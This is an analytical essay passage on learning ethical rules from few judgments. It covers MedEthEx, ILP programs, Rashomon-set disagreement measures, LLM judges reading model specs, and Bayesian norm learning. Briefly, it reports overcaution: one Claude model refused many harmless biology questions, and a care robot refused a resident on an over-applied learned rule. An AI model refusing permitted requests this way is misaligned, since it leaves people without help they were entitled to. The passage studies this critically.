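The two measures differ only in where the maximum is taken. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction is contradicted by at least one competitor, while discrepancy is the largest share contradicted by any single competitor. In an artificial example with 100 data points, four linear models tie for the best accuracy, and any two of them disagree about exactly 50 points, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. But no point gets the same prediction from all four models, so ambiguity is 100 per cent.

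When the competitors are the consistent rule sets, ambiguity equals the share of open cases for any baseline, because in every open case some other rule set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy, however, depends on the baseline. It is 2 of 18 for MedEthEx's principle and for the most specific rule set, but 1 of 18 for the middle one. Mata and colleagues found something similar in the COMPAS data on reoffending, where some rule lists had a lower discrepancy than the list they had used as the baseline.

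Marx and colleagues compute both measures on the training data. They prove that discrepancy is at most 2R + ε, where R is the baseline's error rate and ε is how far a competitor's error rate may exceed it. Strictly consistent rule sets make no errors on the training data, so R and ε are both zero and the measures would show no disagreement. An ethics learner therefore has to compute them on unjudged cases.

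On noisy data, models that fit almost equally well can disagree often, even on the training set. In a COMPAS data set of 5,380 people, the best linear model misclassified 32.7 per cent of the people it was trained on. Among linear models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was 17 per cent. Across eight data sets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. For rule lists with at most three rules, Mata and colleagues found an ambiguity of 29 per cent and a discrepancy of 11 per cent on COMPAS, also at a tolerance of one point. They had prepared the data differently, so these lower figures don't show that rule lists disagree less than linear models.

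To calculate ambiguity exactly, Marx and colleagues take each person and search for the most accurate model that gives that person the opposite prediction. If that model's error is within the limit, the person counts toward the ambiguity. This method is the solver test for open cases from the previous section, with some errors allowed.

Models that estimate a risk rarely give exactly the same number, so *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a conflict only if the estimates differ by at least a chosen amount. The right amount depends on the application. A doctor might not care whether a risk is 40 or 42 per cent unless the threshold for surgery lies between them.

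### What the numbers depend on

The figure of 2 in 18 weights every combination of harm, benefit and autonomy equally, but no hospital sees them equally often. A vaccine prevents illness and otherwise leaves the patient as she was, so at a vaccination clinic most refusals based on false rumours would be open cases. With the same three rule sets, no such refusal would be open on a ward where the treatments mainly relieve symptoms, and so always bring some benefit. To estimate how often the disagreement will matter, the learner has to weight each case by how often it is likely to come up.

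Disagreement can also be more common for some groups than others, which an average doesn't show. Using a COMPAS data set on violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues again compared models whose error was within one percentage point of the best model's. These models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people.

The numbers also depend on whether the learner merges rule sets that differ only in wording. Mata and colleagues' program skips one source of duplicates: swapping two neighbouring rules with the same answer never changes a prediction, so it keeps only one order. Ciaperoni and colleagues count every selection of rules separately, and when they aim to sample uniformly, they mean uniformly over selections. The choice makes a big difference to the vote:

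| What the learner counts | Try again in the some-harm case | Try again in the severe-harm case | Mean disagreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of answering the cases (3) | 33% | 67% | 1.33 cases |
| Texts with at most three rules (11) | 55% | 64% | 1.05 cases |
| Texts of any length (48) | 67% | 83% | 0.74 cases |

In the some-harm case, the majority switches from accepting the refusal to trying again, without any new information about the patient, because MedEthEx's principle has more redundant wordings than its rivals (32 of the 48). The share of open cases, ambiguity and discrepancy are the same in every row because they depend only on whether at least one rule set gives a particular answer, not on how many do.

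But merging the duplicates doesn't make the vote trustworthy. The 49 monotone rule sets that get at most one of the four verdicts wrong are all distinct, yet 36 of them disagree with the ethicists' verdict on the man whose religion forbids the antibiotic. That majority only reflects how many other cases his verdict had constrained, so it isn't evidence that the ethicists were wrong about him.

Estimating disagreement from a sample of models adds another distortion, because the sample can miss competing models. Such estimates are best read as lower bounds. Marx and colleagues tried a convenient method, which was to fit 1,100 logistic regression models with different penalty settings and check where they disagreed. On the data set with an exact ambiguity of 44 per cent and discrepancy of 17 per cent, this gave only 10 and 7 per cent, because the different settings produced similar models and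 missed most of the competing ones. An exact search is not feasible for neural networks, so *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) approximates the two measures from 100 sampled models.

None of these measures accounts for how bad a wrong verdict would be. In the severe-harm case, wrongly accepting the refusal could leave the patient with a serious illness that treatment would have prevented, while wrongly trying again would put her through an unwanted conversation. Less is at stake in the some-harm case, but it adds just as much to the total. Someone could give the cases moral weights before adding them up, but people who disagree about the rules may well disagree about the weights too.

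### When the rules are written in ordinary language

Many rules for AI systems are written in ordinary language rather than as formal conditions, including Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI's "model spec" for its own. Developers often ask a language model to judge whether an answer complies with such a text. The rival rule sets may then be different readings of the same wording. For example, a rule to minimise harm gives one set of verdicts if "harm" covers only physical injury and another if it includes damage to reputation.

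In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measure disagreement by having a panel of "reasonable interpreters" vote on whether an answer complies with a rule, then calculating the entropy of the vote. A reading counts as reasonable if it relies on the text, has some legal or practical support, and doesn't contradict itself. In one experiment, a panel of five open language models judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, one rule at a time. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of 1,000 conversations. For two of them, on recognising a right to equality and on desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85 per cent.

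Consensus can fail because a single rule set disagrees with the rest. Entropy shows how serious the split is a little better than the consensus figure does. With two possible answers, it is 0.722 bits for a four-to-one split and 0.971 bits for a three-to-two split.

He and colleagues then gave the models twelve strategies for reading the rules, based on legal principles of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. On the five most disputed rules, the models generally disagreed most, or nearly most, without this guidance. They argue that restricting the permitted readings can never raise the entropy, but for a single case it can. If an answer complies under 11 of 12 readings, the entropy is 0.414 bits. Ruling out ten of those 11 leaves one reading on each side and raises the entropy to 1 bit. In the experiments, some strategies failed to help with some rules, which fits this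 counterexample better than it fits their argument.

Rewriting the rules lowered the entropy much further. In these tests, one model played all twelve interpreters. The rule "Your response must discourage and oppose torture", which also covers slavery and cruelty, had an average entropy of 0.265 bits over 5,000 conversations. Changing it to say that a response must not promote or condone these things reduced the entropy to 0.027 bits. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, and an answer about train times clearly doesn't promote it, but it's unclear whether such an answer "opposes" it. The new rule is also less demanding, since a chatbot that stays neutral about torture could satisfy it and break the old one. Even so, most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues accept that more consistent judgments don't guarantee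 the reading the rule's author intended.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) study what models do instead of how they judge. They generated over 410,000 requests that bring two values into conflict, such as obeying the user and giving sound business advice, and collected answers from twelve models made by four companies. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). For each request, they calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. The threshold for high disagreement is 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 3 and six score 6. In a more varied subset of 300,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000.

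High disagreement was a useful warning sign of problems in the rules. Zhang and colleagues had three judge models decide by majority whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's spec. All five answers failed on 1.1 per cent of 1,000 requests picked at random, and on 5.1 per cent of those picked from requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. For some requests, the spec's principle of assuming good intentions conflicted with its safety restrictions, so both helping and refusing broke a rule.

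The judges themselves often disagreed. Over 5,000 answers, they flagged 48.1, 36.5 and 35.5 per cent as problematic, and pairs of judges agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent. These figures look better than they are. Judges who flag answers at such rates would agree about 52 per cent of the time by chance, and the actual average of 72 per cent covers only 42 per cent of the distance from there to full agreement. (This is the Fleiss kappa of 0.42 that Zhang and colleagues report.)

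One disputed answer gave a parent a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 rated the answer compliant because everything in it was true. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it noncompliant because leaving out established theories violated the spec's requirement of factual accuracy. The sentence containing that requirement can be read as a rule against stating falsehoods or as a broader rule that also forbids misleading omissions. Both rules forbid an ordinary lie, but only the broader one forbids this curriculum.

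A judge can also disagree with itself. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and a simplified version of OpenAI's spec with 57 rules. The judges saw each rule alone in one condition and all 57 together in the other. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the whole set. So if "violated" scores 1, "unsure" ½ and "not violated" 0, a judge's score for the whole set C should be the highest of its scores for the individual rules c:

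Y_C(s) = max_c Y_c(s).

Liao and colleagues call the judgments on conversation s inconsistent if this equation fails. The equation failed in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two randomly chosen rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57 rules. The judges were nearly always more lenient when given the rules together. In one conversation, a chatbot said that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full set.

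Some of the growth with the number of rules could come from random errors accumulating over more checks. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of its single-rule checks, independently, then 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44 per cent of fully compliant conversations. But random errors wouldn't make the judges consistently more lenient about the same rule. Depending on the judge, between 37 and 45 of the 57 rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, such as being concise or warm, where little is at stake. Others were on rules about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and trying to prevent imminent harm.

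Asking for a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less so. Training worked better, reducing one judge's inconsistency from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent. Liao and colleagues trained that judge to make its verdicts on the full set match its verdicts on single rules, but they consider it equally valid to match the single-rule verdicts to the full-set ones. Legal interpreters often read a rule in light of the rules around it, so the more lenient reading isn't necessarily wrong.

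### Why disagreement among models is only a proxy

Every rule set in a version space reproduces all the verdicts given so far. None of these three studies tested whether its models did the same. Suppose three of five models classify an answer as breaking a rule, but those three would also get a case wrong that the people who wrote the rule had already decided. The disagreement then shows that three models apply the rule incorrectly, and the interpretations that fit the past verdicts might all give the same verdict on the new case.

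Models can also differ for reasons other than how they read the rules. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate filter against biological weapons. Only five of their twelve models came from the company whose spec they tested. Models can also behave differently without differing in their verdicts. When a user asked how to make tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges found all the answers compliant, so the spec left open whether to suggest alternatives.

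These problems make disagreement look larger than it is, but a panel can also make it look too small. Language models learn from overlapping texts and may share a reading that a thoughtful person would reject, or all miss one that a lawyer would notice at once. Five models are an even more haphazard sample of possible readings than 1,100 regression models were of possible classifiers, and those found less than a quarter of the ambiguity. (Full agreement can be mistaken as well, which is a separate problem.)

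The twelve stated strategies are closer to a set of rival rule sets, because we can at least see what each reading is meant to be. But He and colleagues chose them ad hoc, and four of them often captured most of the variation. A more direct way to measure disagreement would be to write out each reading as explicit rules, discard any that gets a decided case wrong, and count the disagreements among the rest.

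## Following one rule set until it is corrected

MedEthEx has the carer try again in both open cases, although the ethicists' judgments don't settle them. Many designers of ethical agents would accept this, because they think an agent should adopt one rule set that fits the judgments, act on it, and change it when somebody finds a case it gets wrong.

The main argument for following one rule set is that the carer has to act. If the agent gives no verdict about a refused injection and the carer goes home, the result is the same as if she had accepted the refusal. Anderson and colleagues therefore require an ethical theory to be complete, meaning that it tells us how to act in any dilemma. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, each of which a stronger duty can override. Ross left intuition to decide which duty is stronger. Anderson and colleagues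 object that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing by calling the convenient duty the strongest. An agent that kept many rule sets and picked one for each occasion would have the same problem, because in an open case each answer has a consistent rule set that supports it.

People can also read a single rule set and dispute it. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend logical rules because people can analyse and adjust them, and they want ethicists to approve any rules that a program generates. They cite an experiment in which participants couldn't work out a concept from the data themselves but could apply the definition that an ILP program had learned. The experiment doesn't show that people would notice a wrong definition.

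To deal with mistakes, Anderson and colleagues appeal to *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's method of going back and forth between principles and judgments about particular cases. They learn a principle from dilemmas on which ethicists agree, then test it on further cases and refine it, so a mistaken principle is a normal stage of the work.

The appeal to Rawls's method supports revising principles, but it doesn't show that an agent should keep only one rule set. A learner that keeps all three monotone rule sets also revises its principles, by deleting the rule sets that a new verdict contradicts. Moreover, that method lets people give up a judgment about a case when it clashes with a principle they have good reason to keep, whereas MedEthEx treats the ethicists' verdicts as fixed.

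### How MedEthEx chooses its principle

MedEthEx describes each judged case by subtracting the wrong action's scores from the right action's scores on preventing harm, benefit and autonomy. For the cancer patient in case 3, trying again scores 2 higher than the wrong action on preventing harm and on benefit, and 2 lower on autonomy, which gives (2, 2, −2). Swapping the actions gives the negative example, (−2, −2, 2).

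The program builds one clause, or list of minimums, from each judged case and lowers the minimums as far as it can without covering a negative example. In case 3, it can lower the minimum for harm from 2 to 1. At 0, the clause would cover trying again with the patient who has the harmless virus in case 2, which scores (0, 2, −2) and is wrong. The minimum for autonomy has to stay at −2, because at −3 the clause would cover trying again with the man who refuses the antibiotic. But the program can lower the minimum for benefit to −4, the lowest possible value, so benefit has no effect on whether this clause applies.

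The four clauses look like this:

| Built from | Harm at least | Benefit at least | Autonomy at least | What it means in this dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept if the refusal is fully autonomous |
| Case 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Accept if there is no harm and less than a large benefit |
| Case 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and there is any harm |
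| Case 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and there is a large benefit |

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would also cover the judged cases, and say that their program is biased towards constraining as few duties as possible. They call the extension of the second clause "somewhat speculative", but argue that one can safely assume the extra cases are positive until evidence shows otherwise.

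In this dilemma, the extension of the second clause makes no difference to any verdict. The extension of the third decides both open cases. If the program had left every minimum at the value in its judged case, the clauses would still have given verdicts in the 16 settled cases. They would have given none in the two open cases, where the benefit difference is 0. The judged cases allow the third clause any minimum for benefit from −4 to 2, and the carer tries again in both open cases if it is 0 or lower. (These figures are again calculated from the published table.)

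The choice of clause also affects what the article concludes about ethics. Anderson and colleagues say that the learned principle supports Ross's view that preventing harm should carry more weight than doing good. Under their principle, any harm justifies trying again, but a benefit must be large to do so. Under the most specific of the three monotone rule sets, a large benefit is enough on its own, but even severe harm is not. The middle rule set treats harm and benefit alike. The ethicists' four verdicts are compatible with all three positions on Ross's claim, so the support for it comes from how the program chooses a clause, not from the ethicists.

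### Choosing the shortest rule set

The preference is more explicit in ILASP, the learner of answer set programs. Law and colleagues invoke Occam's razor to prefer the simplest program, which they define as the one with the fewest literals. A literal is a single statement in a rule, such as "the refusal is not fully autonomous".

Three coins illustrate this. After one toss of each coin, the shortest program that fits just lists the three results. After a second round gives a different combination, the shortest program has two general rules, under which each coin lands on either heads or tails but not both. The first coin landed on heads both times, so a longer program that made it always land on heads would also fit, but ILASP returns the shorter one. If the user later becomes convinced that this coin never lands on tails, she can add a negative example, and ILASP adds an exception for that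 coin. The correction depends on her conviction because no single toss could have shown that tails was impossible.

Ethical rule learners have used similar methods. Dyoub and colleagues use an ILP program called ILED in their customer-service chatbot, and mention ILASP only as future work. ILED keeps one hypothesis and revises it as new cases arrive. With each general rule, it stores detailed rules that record the relevant facts of the cases that support it. When a new case contradicts the general rule, ILED can narrow that rule by adding a condition from the detailed ones. The chatbot experiment was preliminary and used a small set of examples.

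*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) applies a third program, XHAIL, to a robot called Hal in a care home. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a resident asks Hal to take him to the bar. Hal has no rule for this, so it asks its human teacher, Robin, and learns from the annotated examples that going out while positive for the virus is unethical for a resident. Later Sara asks for help getting to the gym. She tested positive two days earlier, without symptoms, so Hal refuses and explains why.

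It's useful that Hal can explain his refusal, and he was probably right about Sara. But the learned rule applies to a resident who is positive at the time of going out. It doesn't settle how long a test result counts, and Hal didn't ask Robin.

### Is the simplest rule set more likely to be right?

Suppose ILASP had to learn when to try again, and could use conditions such as "any harm", "any benefit" and "large benefit". MedEthEx's principle would take two rules with 6 literals in total. The most specific rule set would take 7 literals and the middle one 10, so ILASP would choose MedEthEx's principle because it is the shortest.

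Suppose the programmer adds one more condition to the vocabulary, the total stakes, which is the sum of harm and benefit when each is scored 0, 1 or 2. The middle rule set becomes "try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the total stakes are at least 2", which is a single rule with 3 literals. It is now by far the shortest, and under it the carer accepts the refusal in the some-harm case. This change comes only from adding a convenient phrase, not from learning anything new about the patient or about ethics. Law and colleagues mention a newer system that lets users define their own measure of the best program, which is sensible, but somebody then has to defend the measure.

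There is a respectable argument that simple rules generalise better. Suppose a rule set is wrong in a share ε of cases. It will match m independent, randomly chosen verdicts with probability (1 − ε)^m. If the learner starts with N candidates, the probability that at least one candidate that is wrong that often (or more often) matches every verdict is at most

N(1 − ε)^m.

There are few short rule sets, so N is small, and one that fits many verdicts is unlikely to have done so by luck. But the bound depends on the number of candidates, not their length, so any other collection of the same size would do equally well, provided that the learner chose it before hearing the verdicts. The bound is also useless with so few judgments. For the 175 monotone rule sets and four verdicts, it falls to 5 per cent only when ε reaches 0.87, so the learner can be confident only that the chosen rule set is wrong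 in fewer than 87 per cent of cases. Even that assumes the four cases were a random sample, which they weren't.

Ethics gives a further reason to doubt that shorter rules are more likely to be correct. Anderson and colleagues reject theories with a single principle, such as utilitarianism, because they don't account for the complexity of ethical decisions. If moral truth is too complicated for one principle, it's hard to see why the correct clauses should mention as few duties as possible. Short rules are easier to teach, remember and check, which gives a hospital good reason to adopt them but isn't evidence about what the carer owes the patient.

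None of this shows that MedEthEx is wrong about the open cases. The other two monotone rule sets both give a different verdict in the some-harm case, but neither the number of rule sets that agree nor the number of literals in a rule set is evidence about which verdict is right.

### Whether anyone notices a mistake

This view relies on somebody noticing when the agent is wrong. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a carer who needlessly presses a patient to reconsider hears the same refusal again, which doesn't tell her whether the ethicists would have told her to stop.

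The ethicists could instead test the principle on unjudged cases. If they picked five of the 14 at random, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of missing both open cases. Anderson and colleagues say that finding no counterexample further verifies the principle, but the other two monotone rule sets give the same answers as the principle in most of the cases such a search would cover. Their diagram presents all 14 unjudged cases as further positive examples, which assumes an answer to each, but the article doesn't describe anyone judging them.

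MedEthEx is only an adviser, and its designers point out that an adviser can leave difficult decisions to the human user, since even experts disagree about some dilemmas. That safeguard doesn't work here because the third clause covers both open cases, so the carer sees "try again" exactly as she would in a settled case. The same problem can arise in later work on chatbots. In *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021), the agent learns a new rule when it has no proper rule for evaluating a situation. If an existing rule is too broad and already covers the situation, nothing prompts the agent to learn a new one.

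Even when someone does find a mistake, the correction can go too far. Suppose an ethicist judges that the carer should accept the refusal in the some-harm case. Working through MedEthEx's procedure by hand sets the third clause's minimum for benefit to 1, so that clause no longer covers either open case. The procedure also adds a clause for the new verdict, which has minimums of −1 for benefit and autonomy and ignores harm, because no negative example prevents that. The new clause also covers accepting the refusal in the severe-harm case, so after a judgment about a mild risk, the program would advise the carer to accept the refusal of a misinformed patient who faces a serious illness. The middle rule set fits the new verdict and would have kept "try again" for her, but the program would have skipped it.

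### A language model that keeps one hypothesis

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn a group's norms by watching and taking part. A newcomer, played by a small model, joins two other agents in debating 50 exam questions. The two agents follow an arbitrary norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or beginning every message with the invented word "gramblix". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response." The newcomer has a reason to learn the norm because the others' reasoning helps it answer the questions.

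A second model edits the newcomer's messages. In one design, it compares messages that follow the norm with messages that the group ignored, then writes a single rule. If several rules fit, it is instructed to choose the simplest and most consistent one. After further debates, it checks the transcripts for counterexamples to the rule, then confirms or revises it. In another design, it also estimates what each agent believes about the norm before settling on one hypothesis. This approach is close to what Anderson and colleagues recommend, but it uses a language model instead of a logic program.

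Averaged over the designs and models, newcomers followed the norm 61 per cent of the time when it needed only a small insertion, but only 17 per cent of the time when it required using a word an exact number of times. In the most reliable design, the newcomer edited messages to resemble the transcripts without stating a rule. In a design where the newcomer wrote down a rule and then applied it, it succeeded between 6 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

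Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents habits that the group didn't enforce. The models often included these habits in the rule they learned. In one example, the norm was only to include a lightning bolt, but the learned rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

A rule like this is hard to correct through experience. A newcomer that includes all four items never breaks the real norm, so the others keep answering, and it would have to leave an item out to discover that three of them are unnecessary. Each habit belonged to an individual agent, so the transcripts should have helped, but the models used that evidence poorly. The second design's instructions made things worse by asking whether every message from the newcomer violated the proposed rule. Once the newcomer has learned to comply, the correct rule fails that test, and Wynn and colleagues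 concede that the question can be inappropriate then.

Making the habits use up limited space didn't help either. When messages were limited to 200 words and the habits included opening with a sonnet, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all the models and designs. The norms were deliberately silly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same models would learn about refusals of treatment, which they already know a good deal about. It does show that telling a model to look for counterexamples and keep the simplest rule doesn't guarantee that it will do either.

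### Every learner needs some preference

Defenders of the single rule set can reply that nobody can learn without preferring some hypotheses to others, so it's unfair to object to such a preference. The unrestricted learner had no preference, and four verdicts taught it nothing about the other 14 cases. Wynn and colleagues likewise argue that a newcomer needs a "structural prior", an assumption about the form that following a norm takes. In their experiments, agents with only a memory of past debates largely failed to follow the norms.

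The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify this particular preference. The monotone condition is a moral claim that people can discuss, and it already settles all but two of the cases. Preferring clauses that constrain fewer duties adds verdicts only in those two, and it is a claim about how the rules are written. Someone can accept the monotone condition and still reject the preference for clauses that constrain fewer duties.

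The carer still has to do something in those two cases, and a fixed way of breaking ties is better than a whim, but it needn't depend on clause length. In the severe-harm case, wrongly accepting the refusal would be far worse than wrongly trying again. That seems a much better reason to try again than the number of duties in a clause, but it played no part in MedEthEx's choice.

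## Weighing the rule sets by probability and by harm

A carer who doesn't know which rule set is right can still ask which mistake would be worse and how likely she is to make it. An agent can do the same numerically by giving each rule set a *prior*, the probability that it is right before any evidence comes in. The agent updates these probabilities on verdicts or observed behaviour, then chooses the action with the lowest expected harm. Every rule set that is still plausible influences the choice in proportion to its probability.

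### The expected-cost rule

If the ethicists never make mistakes, updating is simple. Each verdict cuts the probability of the rule sets that contradict it to zero, and the rest keep their relative weights. With equal priors, the three monotone rule sets that fit the four medical verdicts end up with a probability of 1/3 each. (As before, the figures for this example come from calculations on the published table.)

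Let p be the total probability of the rule sets under which the carer should try again. Let A be the cost of wrongly accepting the refusal and T the cost of wrongly trying again, and suppose that the right choice costs nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of pA, and trying again has an expected cost of (1 − p)T. She should try again if

pA > (1 − p)T, which is the same as A/T > (1 − p)/p.

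In the some-harm case p is 1/3, so she should try again if wrongly accepting is more than twice as bad as wrongly trying again. In the severe-harm case p is 2/3, so she should try again if wrongly accepting is more than half as bad, which it almost certainly is given the risk of serious illness. The some-harm case is less clear. If the treatment would only prevent a week of mild illness, letting the patient get ill may not be twice as bad as pressing her again.

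Solving for the probability gives p > T/(A + T), so an agent that acts on a rule whenever its probability passes a fixed threshold is assuming a fixed ratio of A to T. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a robot that learns not to throw away things that belong to somebody. If it is 75 per cent sure that a wallet is Alexis's, it leaves the wallet alone as long as 0.75 is above a threshold that the user has set. The same threshold applies to every object. But binning someone's cherished photograph is far worse than binning their empty soda can, so the robot should need much less certainty to spare the photograph than to spare the can.

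### Evidence from what people do

Verdicts from ethicists are scarce, but an agent can also learn by watching. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, simulate travellers who move around a network to reach their goals. The candidate norms include "never visit this place" and "after this place, go straight to that one". For each candidate, an observer calculates the odds that it is in force, compared with there being no norms at all:

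new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms).

Suppose there are four equally good routes, a norm forbids two of them, and travellers deliberately comply 99 per cent of the time. Seeing someone take a permitted route roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists, because travellers are about twice as likely to choose that route if it does. Seeing someone take a forbidden route divides the odds by 100, so it takes about seven compliant trips to offset one violation. With the settings in the experiments, a reprimand just after a forbidden step multiplies the odds by about 98.

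After 20 observations in which violations were rare, 65 per cent of the routes the observer chose complied with the real norms, and it allowed 96 per cent of all compliant routes. Two earlier methods allowed 5 per cent and 0 per cent of the compliant routes. The simulation expressed its norms in the same language as the Bayesian method, which may have given that method an advantage. The observer followed the norms with the highest odds, even if it rated them less likely than there being no norms, and regardless of how much harm a violation would do.

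People seem to reason in a broadly similar way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops litter. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing the violation, and more likely again after seeing a bystander object. A Bayesian model in which norms affect both desires and actions correlated with their judgments at 0.944 for the tray and 0.934 for the litter. A model with desires but no norms matched the first correlation but reached only 0.772 for the litter.

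Language models use the same evidence less well. In *NormGym* (2026), agents learned norms mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from compliance. One agent kept a mistaken belief about a norm while others made 173 compliant moves that contradicted it, then revised the belief after breaking the norm itself. Even if each of those moves had been only 5 per cent more likely under the correct norm than under the mistaken one, together they should have multiplied the odds of the correct norm by more than 4,000.

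An explanation can be more informative than behaviour. In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent works out the rules of a game from its own experience and from advice. For each candidate set of rules, a language model estimates how likely a speaker who believed those rules would be to give that advice. An ethicist's reasons could be used in the same way to weigh rule sets. "Try again, because she could fall seriously ill" favours the rule sets under which severe harm alone is enough to justify trying again, even if the patient's treatment also had some benefit.

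### Learning the norms of an orchard

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) reports the fullest test of Bayesian norm learning discussed here. Simulated agents share an orchard beside a river and earn a reward for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so agents that pursue only their own reward ruin the orchard. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

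The norms come in two forms. A *prohibition* forbids actions with certain effects, such as moving onto someone else's territory where there are apples. An *obligation* has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. An agent normally plans how to collect apples without breaking the prohibitions it accepts. When an obligation it accepts is triggered, the agent plans how to fulfil that obligation instead.

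The learner uses this planning procedure to interpret other agents' behaviour, assuming that they know the norms and plan accordingly. It assumes that an agent in situation s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q^ν(s, a)), where Q^ν(s, a) is the value of that action when norm ν is in force. An agent is unlikely to take a long detour around a neighbour's apples without a norm against taking them, so seeing the detour raises that norm's probability.

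There are 68 candidate norms, each with a prior of 0.05. They can combine in 2^68 ways, or about 300 billion billion, which is far too many to update. Oldenburg and Tan therefore use a *mean-field approximation*, which treats the norms as independent. The learner updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force:

new P(ν) ∝ P(observed actions | only ν is in force) × old P(ν).

It can then act in two ways. With *thresholding*, it follows every norm whose probability is at least 0.95. With *sampling*, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follows that set for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again. Neither method calculates the expected harm of an action over the possible sets of norms. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.95 is right only if following a norm needlessly is 19 times as bad as breaking a real one, which would be strange for most moral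 rules.

In the main experiment, one learner that used thresholding watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas Oldenburg and Tan say that trial-and-error methods need millions. One exception was the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner's average confidence in that norm was only 0.4.

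By the end, the learner had accepted 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. That fell to 6 per cent when the experienced agents followed just one norm. If the probabilities had been accurate, at least 95 per cent of the norms above the threshold should have been real. Some of the extra norms were harmless because they were redundant. For example, an obligation to clean the river at 30 per cent pollution already covers 40 per cent. Others were mistakes. Because the river was cleaned regularly, the learner never saw agents move when it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and concluded that they mustn't.

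Following the norms did help the group. The agents collected more apples in total and fewer fields dried out, mostly thanks to the cleaning.

Oldenburg and Tan also had agents die and be replaced by newcomers who had to learn the norms from scratch. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. One likely reason is that the agents sampled a new set of norms every 10 steps, so an agent on its way to clean the river could draw a set without that duty and go back to picking apples. Newcomers then had less chance to see the duty carried out.

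When three learners started with no established norms, they gradually agreed on some. Many were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east, which apparently emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. (The published table gives 0.46 per cent, but 13 runs can't produce a share that small, so the figure must be a proportion.) By observing a group, a learner can find out which norms it follows, but not whether they are good. On a ward where staff always press patients to accept treatment because refusals mean extra paperwork, a learner would conclude that staff have a duty to press them.

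### When linked judgments are treated as independent

Oldenburg and Tan think the mean-field approximation contributed to the overlapping norms because it prevents *explaining away*. Normally, once one norm accounts for some behaviour, there is less reason to believe in another norm that would also account for it. A learner that updates each norm separately counts the behaviour as full evidence for both.

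The medical example is analogous, although it involves separate cases, whereas the orchard learner separates norms. The probability of "try again" is 1/3 in the some-harm case and 2/3 in the severe-harm case. If a learner stores only those two numbers and treats them as independent, it gives a probability of 1/3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1/9 to trying again for some harm but accepting for severe harm, a combination that no consistent rule set prescribes. If the carer sampled her policy from these numbers, one time in nine she would press the patient with the milder risk and leave the other to a serious illness.

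The loss may not matter for a single decision, because the expected-cost rule needs only the probability for the case at hand, but it matters as soon as the learner receives a new judgment. Suppose an ethicist says that the carer should try again in the some-harm case. Only MedEthEx's principle fits that judgment, so the probability of "try again" in the severe-harm case should rise from 2/3 to 1, but the learner that treats the cases as independent leaves it at 2/3.

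### Guarding against the worst plausible rule set

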